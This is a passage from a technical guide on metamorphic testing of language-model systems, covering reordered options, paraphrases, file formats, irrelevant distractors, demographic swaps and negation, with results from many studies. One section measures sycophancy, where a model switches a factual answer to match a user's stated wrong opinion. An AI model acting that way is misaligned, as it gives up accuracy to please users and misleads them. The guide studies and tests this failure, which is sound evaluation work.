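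This left 220 pairs of problems. GPT-4-turbo solved 94.1% of the originals and 85.0% of the rearranged versions, and GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures probably overstate the effect of a random rearrangement, because the researchers used a program to search for orders that made a model fail.

In one of the rearranged problems, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. After getting home he pays for something with half of the remaining bills, then triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem adds at the end that he lost 10 bills while getting home. The loss came before the payment, so he had 40 bills when he got home and 20 after paying. Tripling his money gave him the value of 60 bills, or 240 five-dollar bills. A model that followed the order of the sentences subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290. Many people would have to read this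 version twice, but the relation is still valid because it requires only that the correct answer stay the same, not that the two versions be equally easy.

Some systems retrieve documents before they answer and pass them to the model as a list. The matching relation is that the same documents in a different order should produce the same answer. This is valid if the specification makes the answer depend only on the documents' contents. But if a search returns two undated versions of a shop's returns policy, newest first, the order is the only sign of which policy applies, and a system may be right to change its answer when the tester swaps them. The relation holds again if each document includes its date.

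A test of this relation should use as many documents as the real system retrieves, because a test with three short documents could easily miss a fault that appears with thirty long ones. Chen, Chi and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that models do best when the relevant information is at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it is in the middle. Position made no difference in Chen, Chi and colleagues' own problems, which were at most about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. On proofs with 8 rules in the ideal order, PaLM 2-L scored 67% or 68% whether the rules it needed came before, between or after ten irrelevant ones.

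### The options of a multiple-choice question

If the tester shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, the system should choose the same option as before. The test program has to compare the text of the options rather than their letters, because shuffling may move the correct answer from B to D. The relation also applies only when exactly one option is correct. If a question asks for a European capital and offers both Paris and Rome, a correct system may choose either.

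Options that refer to other options cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a question asks which number is prime and offers 4, 6, 7 and "none of the above", in that order. The answer is 7. If a shuffle produces 4, "none of the above", 6, 7, then 7 is still correct, but so is "none of the above", since the only option above it is 4. The tester can leave out such questions, keep "none of the above" last, or change it to "none of the other options". An option such as "both A and B" needs new letters whenever the options move.

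Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested this relation on eight reasoning models with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Each question had five options. Ku compared each model's accuracy before and after one shuffle and counted the questions that a model got right in only one of the two orders. As a share of all the questions, the changes were:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right in only one order |
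|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

For the strongest models, any effect of option order is too small to matter on this test. But these models scored close to perfect, which leaves little room for an effect to appear, so a harder test might reveal a larger one.

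The two small models changed their answers on 25% to 30% of the questions, but their average accuracy hardly moved because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This balance shows only that neither order was better on average. Ku takes it as a sign of random answering, but it could also occur if shuffling moved the correct option to a favourable position in some questions and an unfavourable one in others. Ku's repeated runs do support the idea that much of the change was random, since the 7B model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35.3% of the questions.

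Shuffling the options changes both their positions and their letters. *Prism-1* (2026) reports the effect of each change separately in small models that choose an option directly. When only the letters moved, Gemma 4 12B changed 9.1% of its answers and Qwen3-8B changed 14.0%. When the options moved but kept their letters, the models changed 12.0% and 22.7% of their answers, at least as many as after a full shuffle.

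Reordering even the options that a model rates as unlikely can change its answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-8B with 20 options per question. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of the model's answers, and shuffling only the unlikely ones, while the three likely options kept their positions and letters, changed 15.3%.

A developer can make any system pass this relation by sorting the options alphabetically before they reach the model, because every shuffled version then becomes the same input. The model's answers still depend on the order, though. In the *Prism-1* experiments, sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% of Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's, with no change in accuracy.

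Training on shuffled options reduces a model's dependence on option order but does not remove it. *Maya a1* (2026) compares two versions of a small model on 270 questions, each with 12 options presented in 24 orders. The version trained without shuffling changed its answer to 13.0% of the questions, and the version trained with shuffling changed its answer to 10.7%. The second version no longer had a measurable preference for any position, so the remaining changes must have come from something else, perhaps how particular options affect each other.

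Models are often wrong on questions where they violate the relation, so violations are a useful warning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested each question with the correct option in each of four positions. On questions where the model's usual answer changed with the order, its accuracy was only about 44%. On some other questions, the model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders. The relation cannot detect those errors, and the model's stated confidence in those answers remained high.

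### Synonyms and paraphrases

When an input is reworded without changing its meaning, the answer should stay the same. Whether two texts count as having the same meaning depends on how finely the specification distinguishes outputs. For example, Zheng and colleagues change "good" to "excellent", which should not affect the correct answer when there are three labels but could affect a ten-point score.

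This follows from how labels relate to scores. Suppose a correct system gives each text a score *s*(*x*) and a function *h* turns the score into a label, for example by calling everything above 6 positive. Then

$$s(x_1) = s(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; h(s(x_1)) = h(s(x_2)),$$

but the reverse is false. If "good" scores 7 and "excellent" scores 9, both are positive. An invariance relation that is valid for scores is therefore also valid for labels computed from them, while one that is valid for labels may fail for scores. A team that replaces its three labels with a ten-point scale has to check all its invariance relations again.

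For the ten-point scale, the tester can instead use a directional relation, which requires "excellent" to score at least as high as "good". This relation can also detect faults that the relation for labels misses, such as a failure to tell mild praise from strong praise.

Changing "good" to "excellent" can fail even for labels if the sentence contains a negation. "The movie is not good" is negative, whereas "The movie is not excellent" could come from someone who quite liked it. The input relation therefore has to exclude negated sentences. True synonyms are safer, but they fail when the question is about the words themselves, such as which word the author uses for the storm.

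Changing a sentence from active to passive voice usually keeps its meaning. "The committee rejected the proposal" and "The proposal was rejected by the committee" report the same event. But the meaning can change in sentences with words such as "every" and "one". "Every student read one book" allows each student to have read a different book, while "One book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same book. A passive sentence can also leave out who did something, and then a question about that person has no answer. Whether a rewording should change the output also depends on the task. In the catalogue by Cho and colleagues, a change of tense should leave a review's sentiment the same but change the answer to a question, since "Who is the mayor?" and "Who was the mayor?" refer to different people.

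Changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" is another paraphrase with a condition: it preserves the meaning in a queue where everyone faces the same way. If Amy and Bob face each other, each is in front of the other and neither is behind. Jiang and Zhai's queues meet the condition, but rewording all the statements this way lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.1 points and GPT-5's by 11.2, on top of any effect of reshuffling. Both models answered with little or no reasoning, and the rewording affected them much more than the reordering did.

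Average accuracy can hide this sensitivity. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original queues and 72.0% on versions with some statements reworded, but in 32.9% of pairs it answered only one of the two versions correctly.

Paraphrasing ordinary exam questions also lowers the scores of small models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 percentage points for two models with about 7 billion parameters on a set of school science questions. Some of the loss may be due to memorization, if a model saw the original questions and answers during training. In that case, paraphrasing should lower scores more on older benchmarks, which have had more time to get into the training data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports such a tendency, but it was too weak to be statistically significant.

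It is harder to establish whether the strongest models have become less sensitive to paraphrasing than to establish this for premise or option order. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers several kinds of small changes to questions, found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust on most, but not all, of the benchmarks tested. Ku found that GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with three very different instructions, one of which told it to reply with a single letter. Only the instructions varied, and the questions stayed the same. The results from reasoning models suggest that sensitivity to paraphrasing has shrunk, but they don't measure paraphrases of the questions directly.

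### Typing errors, capitals and spacing

A typing error should not change the answer if a reader can still tell which word the writer meant. This excludes errors that produce another real word, such as "not" for "now", from the test. Changing capital letters can also change the meaning, as when "US" (the country) becomes "us".

Capitals can also express emphasis. In the catalogue, capitalising a question should not change its answer, but writing the nouns and adjectives of a review in capitals should make the sentiment stronger, as should replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark. A system that returns only a label should label both "The food was terrible." and "The FOOD was TERRIBLE!" as negative, but a system that returns a score may be right to give the second a lower one.

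Changes to quotation marks and line breaks, which people barely notice, can affect model rankings more than typing errors do. *Brittlebench* measures the correlation between models' rankings on original and altered questions, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.82 for typing errors, 0.84 to 0.89 for three kinds of paraphrase, 0.67 for changes to quotation marks and 0.63 for changes to line breaks. With worked examples, it was 0.95 for typing errors but only 0.74 for quotation marks and for line breaks. A comparison between two models may therefore depend on formatting that nobody chose deliberately.

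### File formats

Many users now upload a file instead of typing their text. The product has to extract the file's contents before the model can read them, and the steps differ by file type. Converting a file to another format should not change the answer if the conversion preserves everything relevant. But a conversion can lose relevant information without anyone noticing. For example, if a lawyer has struck through a clause in a contract and the tester saves the contract as plain text, the strikethrough disappears and the clause seems to be in force again.

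Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested format changes on 250 records from each of four datasets, covering medical exam questions, medical priority decisions, decisions that could involve discrimination, and credit card defaults. They saved each record as plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (a table of comma-separated values). They uploaded every file three times to each of four products, based on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long, for a total of 48,000 runs.

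In one case from the study, the GPT-4o product had to decide which of two patients should get care first. It concluded that neither was more urgent when given the plain text file, but gave priority to Patient A when given the CSV file. It cited the patients' employment, which has no bearing on medical urgency.

Zhang and colleagues checked three relations. Write $\phi(x, f)$ for record *x* saved in format *f*. For any two formats $f_i$ and $f_j$ that preserve the meaning:

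- The decision *D* should be the same: $D(\phi(x, f_i)) = D(\phi(x, f_j))$.
- The evidence *E* that the product cites should be similar: $\mathrm{Sim}(E(\phi(x, f_i)), E(\phi(x, f_j))) \geq 0.3$.
- The stability *S* should be the same: $S(\phi(x, f_i)) = S(\phi(x, f_j))$, where *S* is 1 if all three runs give the same decision and 0 otherwise.

The program compares evidence by assigning each cited fact to a category and dividing the number of categories that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If one answer cites age and symptoms and the other cites age, occupation and income, they share one category out of four, so the score is 0.25, which counts as a violation.

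The decision relation failed for 41.33% of records on average, the evidence relation for 25.14% and the stability relation for 45.33%. The failure rate for decisions ranged from 8.80% for the Claude product on the discrimination questions to 91.60% for the Gemini product on credit card defaults. A record counts as a violation if any two of its four formats disagree, so these rates are higher than comparing two formats would give.

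CSV caused most of the problems. On the medical priority decisions, average accuracy was 93.05% with plain text and 67.92% with CSV. The product based on Qwen-Long lost 56 points on this task, the largest drop in the detailed results, although the study's abstract gives a maximum of 53.63%. As with GPT-5-mini, average accuracy could stay similar even when many answers changed. The Claude product scored 55.43% on the medical exam questions in Markdown and 57.16% in JSON, but the two formats led to different decisions for 16.14% of the questions.

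The decision relation is valid as long as the conversion keeps the content, and two experts who checked 20 sets of files found no differences in meaning. The evidence relation is less secure because two good answers can reach the same decision from different facts, unless the specification states which facts the system must cite. The decision stayed the same in 36.44% of the evidence violations, and some of these may be false alarms.

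The stability relation requires only that the formats be equally stable, so a product that gives unpredictable answers in every format can satisfy it. With only three runs, the result also depends on chance, because a record whose decision changes once in twenty runs will usually look stable but sometimes look unstable.

Instability also explains some of the changed decisions. The GPT-4o product gave the same medical priority decision three times in a row for more than 95% of records in plain text, Markdown and JSON, but for only 14% in CSV. Taking the majority decision from three runs lowered the rate of decision violations by only 7.08 percentage points on average across the two datasets where Zhang and colleagues tried it.

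Converting every file to the best format for the product and task lowered the violation rate by 44.21 points, which removed nearly all the violations. This was almost inevitable, because conversion turns all four versions into the same file. The effect on accuracy is better evidence that conversion helps. The GPT-4o product made 69.93% of the medical priority decisions correctly from CSV files and 98.67% after conversion to Markdown.

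These results apply to whole products, including the software that reads the files, so they don't show how much of the fault lies with the language models. Some of the models, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, were also fairly old by the time of the study. A developer would have to repeat the test on a current product, and could start by comparing plain text with CSV.

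## Adding content that should not matter

Adding a sentence that is irrelevant to the task should not change the answer. If *x* is the source input, *c* is the added content and *x* + *c* is the follow-up input, the relation is

$$c \text{ is irrelevant to the task on } x \;\Rightarrow\; f(x + c) = f(x).$$

The claim that adding irrelevant content leaves the correct answer unchanged can hardly be false, because content that changes the correct answer is relevant by definition. It is harder to decide whether a particular *c* is irrelevant, which depends on the specification. Suppose the tester adds "The hotel is opposite the bus station" to a review. If the system decides whether the guest complained about the food, its answer should stay the same. If it lists the places in the review, the list should get longer. If it scores how happy the guest was, the correct result is unclear, since a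 bus station may be convenient or noisy.

Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes relations that add irrelevant sentences to a question or passage, remove them from a passage, or add an irrelevant option to a multiple-choice question. One relation for sentiment analysis needs a weaker assumption. The tester adds a random sentence to two reviews, and the more positive review should stay more positive. If both reviews get the same sentence, it may carry some sentiment, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.

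Added content can also matter when it contains no relevant facts. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small model had to continue the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top responses included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, the top responses shifted to words like "Spanish". The added sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer the writer has in mind. A tester who classed it as irrelevant would report a sensible change as a violation.

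### Making sure that an addition is irrelevant

The answer to the problem "A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" is 4 × 12 − 30 = 18. The tester inserts "The baker's oven is 6 years old" before the question. If the system now answers 12, it violates the relation, probably because it subtracted the age of the oven.

The oven is a safe choice because it has nothing to do with counting rolls. A program can add sentences on unrelated topics to thousands of inputs, but these may be easy for a system to ignore, which would make the test weak. *DAGGER* (2026) describes harder-to-ignore additions about the same kind of object but a different person or event. In this example, the tester could add "The baker's sister made 6 rolls at home."

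For some tasks, the tester can prove that an added fact does not affect the correct answer. The number of rolls left is *tr* − *s*, where *t* is the number of trays, *r* the rolls per tray and *s* the rolls sold. The sister's rolls do not appear in this formula, so their number cannot change the result. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this idea on a larger scale in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*. They built arithmetic problems from graphs of the reasoning steps and inserted distractors at controlled points. The distractors affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic in the models they tested.

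Deduction allows an even simpler proof in one direction. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion *q*, then it still entails *q* after the tester adds any further premise *r*:

$$\Gamma \vdash q \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma \cup \{r\} \vdash q.$$

A tester can therefore add any rule to a problem whose correct answer is "yes, it follows". When the correct answer is "no", the new rule might supply the missing step, so the tester has to check that it doesn't.

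Such proofs apply only to the formula, not to the English wording. Suppose the inserted sentence is "Six of the rolls are slightly burnt." The number of burnt rolls doesn't appear in *tr* − *s* either, but some readers will assume that the baker throws them away. Only someone who reads the whole problem can notice this, so a person needs to check additions on the same topic even when the tester derived them from a formula.

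### When a reader takes the addition as a hint

People who subtract the burnt rolls are following an ordinary rule of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers and listeners cooperate by observing certain maxims, and *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gives one of them as "Be relevant in your utterance." When a remark seems irrelevant, the listener looks for an assumption that would make it relevant. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) sets out Grice's definition of implicature, which also requires the speaker to expect that the listener can work out that assumption. The burnt rolls matter only if they no longer count, so the listener concludes that the speaker wants them subtracted.

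School problems strengthen this expectation, because they usually contain only the numbers that the solution needs. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes how pupils learn the "rules of the game" and turn the numbers and keywords directly into an equation, a shortcut that often works on standard problems. According to *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), questions that invite a possibly appropriate inference were disproportionately hard for both people and weaker language models.

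A tester can remove the doubt by changing the question to "How many rolls are left, including burnt ones?" or by stating that burnt rolls sell like the others. The tester can also warn in the instruction that some problems contain unnecessary information, as long as the warning appears with both the source input and the follow-up input. These changes make the relation more reliable but also make the test easier, because the wording helps the system identify what to ignore.

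An irrelevant paragraph in an email thread or a set of search results is also less likely to look like a hint than an extra sentence in a three-sentence puzzle, because people don't expect every line of a thread or every search result to be relevant to the question.

### Distraction experiments in 2023 and 2024

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems. Templates varied the sentence's topic, the size of its number, and whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, such as her neighbour. This produced 58,052 versions. They checked by hand that the additions were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged, and ran their tests on a sample of 4,000.

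The main model was Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. When the prompt included one example solved step by step, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. Accuracy fell further when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%).

In one problem, Maria uses a bar of soap that costs $8 every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With another style of prompt, the model applied the 10 months to Maria's soap and answered $960.

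Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved with every added sentence they tried. This is a very strict measure, because a model had to solve about 40 versions of each problem. With one run per problem, the figure was 6% for the step-by-step prompt and at most 18% for any of the basic prompts. Putting an irrelevant sentence into the prompt's solved example raised the best figure to 28%. The step-by-step prompt's average accuracy was 72.4%. It rose to 88.1% when they took the majority answer from 20 runs, and to 77.8% when they instead told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. The gain from this instruction suggests that some errors came from treating the added sentence as part of the problem.

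In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a variant of this set, GSM-NoOp, they added statements that seem relevant but do not affect the answer. (A "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing.) In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

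| Model | New names and numbers | With an added no-op statement |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the no-op statement, into the prompt. This made little difference to the models they examined most closely, although some weaker models did much better.

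### Objections to GSM-NoOp

Some of the published criticism of *GSM-Symbolic* concerns its changes to names and numbers. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* questions the paper's statistics. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of its models and found that new names and numbers changed accuracy significantly in only 8 of them. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. They explicitly left out the versions with irrelevant statements, where the effects are much larger. Even if each of GPT-4o's scores in the table came from only 100 independent problems, the difference between them would be more than five standard errors.

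The more serious objection is that many no-op statements may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 problems, following the published examples. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. In one statement that failed, an item was on sale for €12 last month, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use. In one that passed, a discount applies to orders of 50 or more anchors, but the customer is buying fewer.

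With all 945 statements, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. With the 117 that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically significant. Newer models can't fully explain the smaller drops, because GPT-4o was also tested in the original experiment.

The filter's results depend on which model does the judging. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, 36% of the statements passed instead of 12%. The two judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), although accuracy held up under both. A language model may also label a statement ambiguous because models handle it poorly, and removing such statements would make the drop disappear even if they were not ambiguous. Human judges who had not seen any model's answers would be a better check.

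Apple's examples vary in this respect. The kiwi problem is sound, because small kiwis still count toward the total. Another problem gives current prices and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The total is $291, but o1-preview wrongly took off 10% and answered $261.90. A careful reader can see that last year's prices don't matter, but "assuming" normally introduces something the reader should use. The drop on GSM-NoOp therefore can't serve as an error rate until someone has separated the sound problems from the unsound ones.

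### Reasoning models and long irrelevant contexts

Many products supply a model with long documents or chat histories, most of which may have nothing to do with the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested the effect of irrelevant text on 11 sets of tasks. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", a text that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard negatives.

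The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from a much smaller model and depends on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. The small model's score on one set of tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard negatives, and this largely determined the result. An ordinary average would have fallen by about 45%.

Random documents are also a fairer test than hard negatives. Lee and colleagues removed additions that helped with the answer, but an unhelpful addition can still be relevant. If a hard negative contains a false statement about the subject of the question, the system has conflicting evidence, and the specification has to define which source the system should trust.

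Logic problems avoid this difficulty because the tester can check that the proof does not use the extra rules. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules added. Most remained stable with 32 extra rules, and several made no mistakes with 128, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64 extra rules. Reasoning models were not consistently better than the others.

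Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used additions that nobody could take as a hint. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made from random letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. To see what happened to individual questions, they estimated how often a model answered each one correctly with and without the invented words. If $\Delta_i$ is the change for question *i*, their measure of instability is

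$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Suppose the invented words lower a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 90% to 50% and raise its chance on another from 50% to 90%. Average accuracy does not change, but the instability is 40%. The researchers ran each question 20 times with the additions and 20 times without them, and they subtracted the instability that random variation alone would produce.

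Instability reached 4.9% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for the least stable model, a small version of Gemini. For Mistral Large 3, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by 3.0 points on average, but by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Different models had trouble with different questions, so a tester cannot reuse one model's list of fragile questions for another. Random web pages and earlier conversations also caused instability.

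These models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and Zhang, Koyejo and Yang report that more reasoning partly reduced the instability. Lee and colleagues instead found that accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer about inputs with distractors. The difference may be due to the kind of text added, since invented words give a model nothing to reason about, whereas a hard negative gives it material for a plausible but wrong argument. Another possible explanation is that models reason for longer when a question is harder.

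### A user's stated opinion

Adding the user's opinion about the answer should not change the system's answer either. If a system answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" but "Sydney" when the user adds "I think it's Sydney", this is a sign of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The relation is valid because both versions of the question have the same correct answer. The rest of the reply may reasonably differ, for example by politely correcting the user, so the test program should compare only the answers.

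A changed answer does not prove sycophancy, because even meaningless text can change a model's answer. The tester can separate the two by also adding a neutral sentence of similar length. Let $o_a$ be a sentence in favour of a wrong answer *a*, and let *n* be the neutral sentence. The effect of the opinion is then

$$P\big(f(x + o_a) = a\big) - P\big(f(x + n) = a\big).$$

If a system gives the wrong answer *a* to 30 of 500 questions after the opinion and to 5 of the same 500 after the neutral sentence, the effect is 6% − 1%, or 5 percentage points. The tester should include correct opinions as well, since a system that contradicts every user would otherwise pass.

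The relation is less reliable when the opinion contains evidence. For example, "I think the meeting is on Thursday, because Priya moved it" gives the system a new fact. If the specification asks for a probability instead of a definite answer, an expert's opinion may be a good reason to adjust that probability. Questions of taste have no fixed answer, so the relation doesn't apply to them in this form.

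Even a preference about style can change a factual answer. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) describes a case in which the user had asked for explanations with practical examples. The model chose "A cat has nine lives" as the answer to a factual question and illustrated it with a cat that survives a fall, a fight and a near miss with a car.

### Demographic details

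A tester can look for bias by changing a person's sex, age or ethnic background and checking whether the decision changes. The survey by Zheng and colleagues includes several such studies. For a system that decides on loans, the tester might change "Mr Hill" to "Ms Hill" and keep the income and debts the same. The relation is valid if the specification forbids the system from considering sex, even if sex is correlated with repayment.

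In medicine, changing a patient's sex or age can change the correct answer. If a 28-year-old woman has sudden pain in her lower abdomen, a doctor has to consider an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can be life-threatening. If the tester changes "woman" to "man", or 28 to 78, the doctor can normally rule this out, so a correct system may recommend different tests. For a question about how to clean a small cut, an adult patient's sex is irrelevant and the relation holds. Someone with medical knowledge has to sort the questions, and those where sex or age matters need a directional relation. Otherwise, a system that ignores the patient's sex would pass every test, although it could miss an ectopic pregnancy.

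Swapping a detail is usually better than adding one. If the tester adds "The applicant is a woman" to an application that did not mention sex, the system may treat sex as relevant because it was mentioned. Swapping "Mr Hill" for "Ms Hill" keeps any such effect in both versions, since both indicate the applicant's sex.

The direction of the changes helps to distinguish bias from instability. Suppose a tester swaps the title in 1,000 applications from men and the decision changes in 60 of them. If 32 go from approval to rejection and 28 go the other way, the system may just be unstable, and repeated runs on unchanged applications would show whether it is. If 50 become rejections and only 10 become approvals, McNemar's test gives

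$$z = \frac{50 - 10}{\sqrt{50 + 10}} \approx 5.2,$$

which is strong evidence that the system treats women less favourably. An even balance doesn't prove that the system is fair, because it could favour women in one occupation and men in another.

Bias can also depend on the rest of the input. BBQ, one of the task sets Lee and colleagues used, tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.0 on it without additions, 90.0 with a random document and 60.5 with a hard negative. The large drop is attributed to random content in the study's text but listed under hard negatives in its table. A swap test on short, clean applications may therefore miss bias that appears when the same application arrives with other documents, so the tester should use inputs as long and cluttered as the real ones.

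## Negation and logical links between answers

A system that always gives the same answer passes every invariance relation. If a fact-checking system answers "true" to every statement, its answer never changes when the tester paraphrases a statement, reorders a passage or adds an irrelevant sentence. A test that uses only such relations therefore reports no violations, although the system is useless. A directional relation exposes the fault because the system answers "true" to both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", and one of these statements must be false.

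A negation relation isn't enough on its own either. Suppose a system answers "false" whenever a statement contains the word "not", and "true" otherwise. It passes the negation test because its answer reverses every time the tester adds or removes "not". An invariance relation detects this fault. "Penguins do not fly" and "Penguins are flightless" mean the same, but the system answers "false" to the first and "true" to the second.

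### Which changes reverse a yes-or-no answer

Negating a statement reverses the correct answer only if exactly one of the two versions must be true. Logicians call such pairs contradictories, and "All birds fly" and "Not all birds fly" are an example. "All birds fly" and "No birds fly" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Penguins make the first false and robins make the second false, so a correct system answers "no" to both, and a test that requires opposite answers reports a fault that doesn't exist.

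Most antonyms are contraries too, because they leave a middle ground. Lukewarm soup, for example, is neither hot nor cold. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes relations that replace a comparative word in a question with its antonym, or "before" with "after", and require a different answer. Both kinds of replacement have exceptions. If Anna and Ben are the same height, the answer to both "Is Anna taller than Ben?" and "Is Anna shorter than Ben?" is "no". Similarly, if two events happen at the same time, neither is before or after the other.

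If *f* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the valid output relations are:

| Pair | Example | Output relation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | "All birds fly" and "Not all birds fly" | $f(A) + f(B) = 1$ |
| Contraries, including most antonyms | "All birds fly" and "No birds fly" | $f(A) + f(B) \leq 1$ |
| Subcontraries (can both be true but not both false) | "Some birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" | $f(A) + f(B) \geq 1$ |
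| Double negation | "It is raining" and "It is not false that it is raining" | $f(A) = f(B)$ |

The inequalities are weaker tests. A system that always answers "no" satisfies the relation for contraries, and one that always answers "yes" satisfies the relation for subcontraries. Only contradictories catch both, so a tester should use them where possible. The safest way to write one is to put "It is not the case that" in front of the whole statement. This is clumsy, but putting "not" inside the statement can make it ambiguous. For example, "All birds do not fly" could mean that no birds fly or that some don't.

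Double negation needs similar care. Zheng and colleagues describe a study that treats it as preserving meaning. That works for "not false", but "She is not unhappy" does not quite mean "She is happy", because she may be neither.

### Negation when more than two answers are possible

In natural language inference, negating the hypothesis should change the label "entailment" to "contradiction" and vice versa, but "neutral" should stay "neutral". For example, the premise "A man is holding a guitar" neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis "The man is a professional musician", and the same is true of "The man is not a professional musician".

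This follows from the definitions. A premise entails a hypothesis if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. Equivalently, the premise and the negated hypothesis cannot both be true, which is the definition of a contradiction. No comparable rule exists for negating the premise. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", but "A man is not playing a guitar" can be true whether or not he is playing another instrument.

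In sentiment analysis, the effect of a negation depends on what the tester negates. Changing "The acting was superb and the cinema was full" to "the cinema was not full" should not change the label. Changing "superb" to "not superb" makes the review less favorable, but it may still be positive. The valid output relation for a word of praise is therefore that the negated version scores lower than the original. For a word of criticism, the negated version should score higher, since "not terrible" is better than "terrible".

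Open questions allow only a weak relation. The answers to "Who won the match?" and "Who did not win the match?" should differ, unless the passage never mentions a match, in which case "unknown" is correct for both.

These conditions matter for interpreting the failure rates that Cho and colleagues measured. Adding a negation and substituting antonyms each produced violations in 27% of test groups, averaged over GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. But LLMorph applied both relations to all four of its tasks and counted any unchanged answer as a violation. A correct system would give the same answer for neutral premise and hypothesis pairs, unanswerable questions and reviews where the change affected a minor detail, so the 27% is not an error rate. The catalogue contains the stricter relation for natural language inference, which negates the hypothesis and requires the opposite label, but it is not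 among the 36 that LLMorph includes.

Repeated runs on unchanged input are a less useful baseline for negation tests than for invariance tests. If a test requires answers to differ, a model can pass it through random variation. An unstable model can therefore look better at negation than a stable one.

### Asking a question and its inverse

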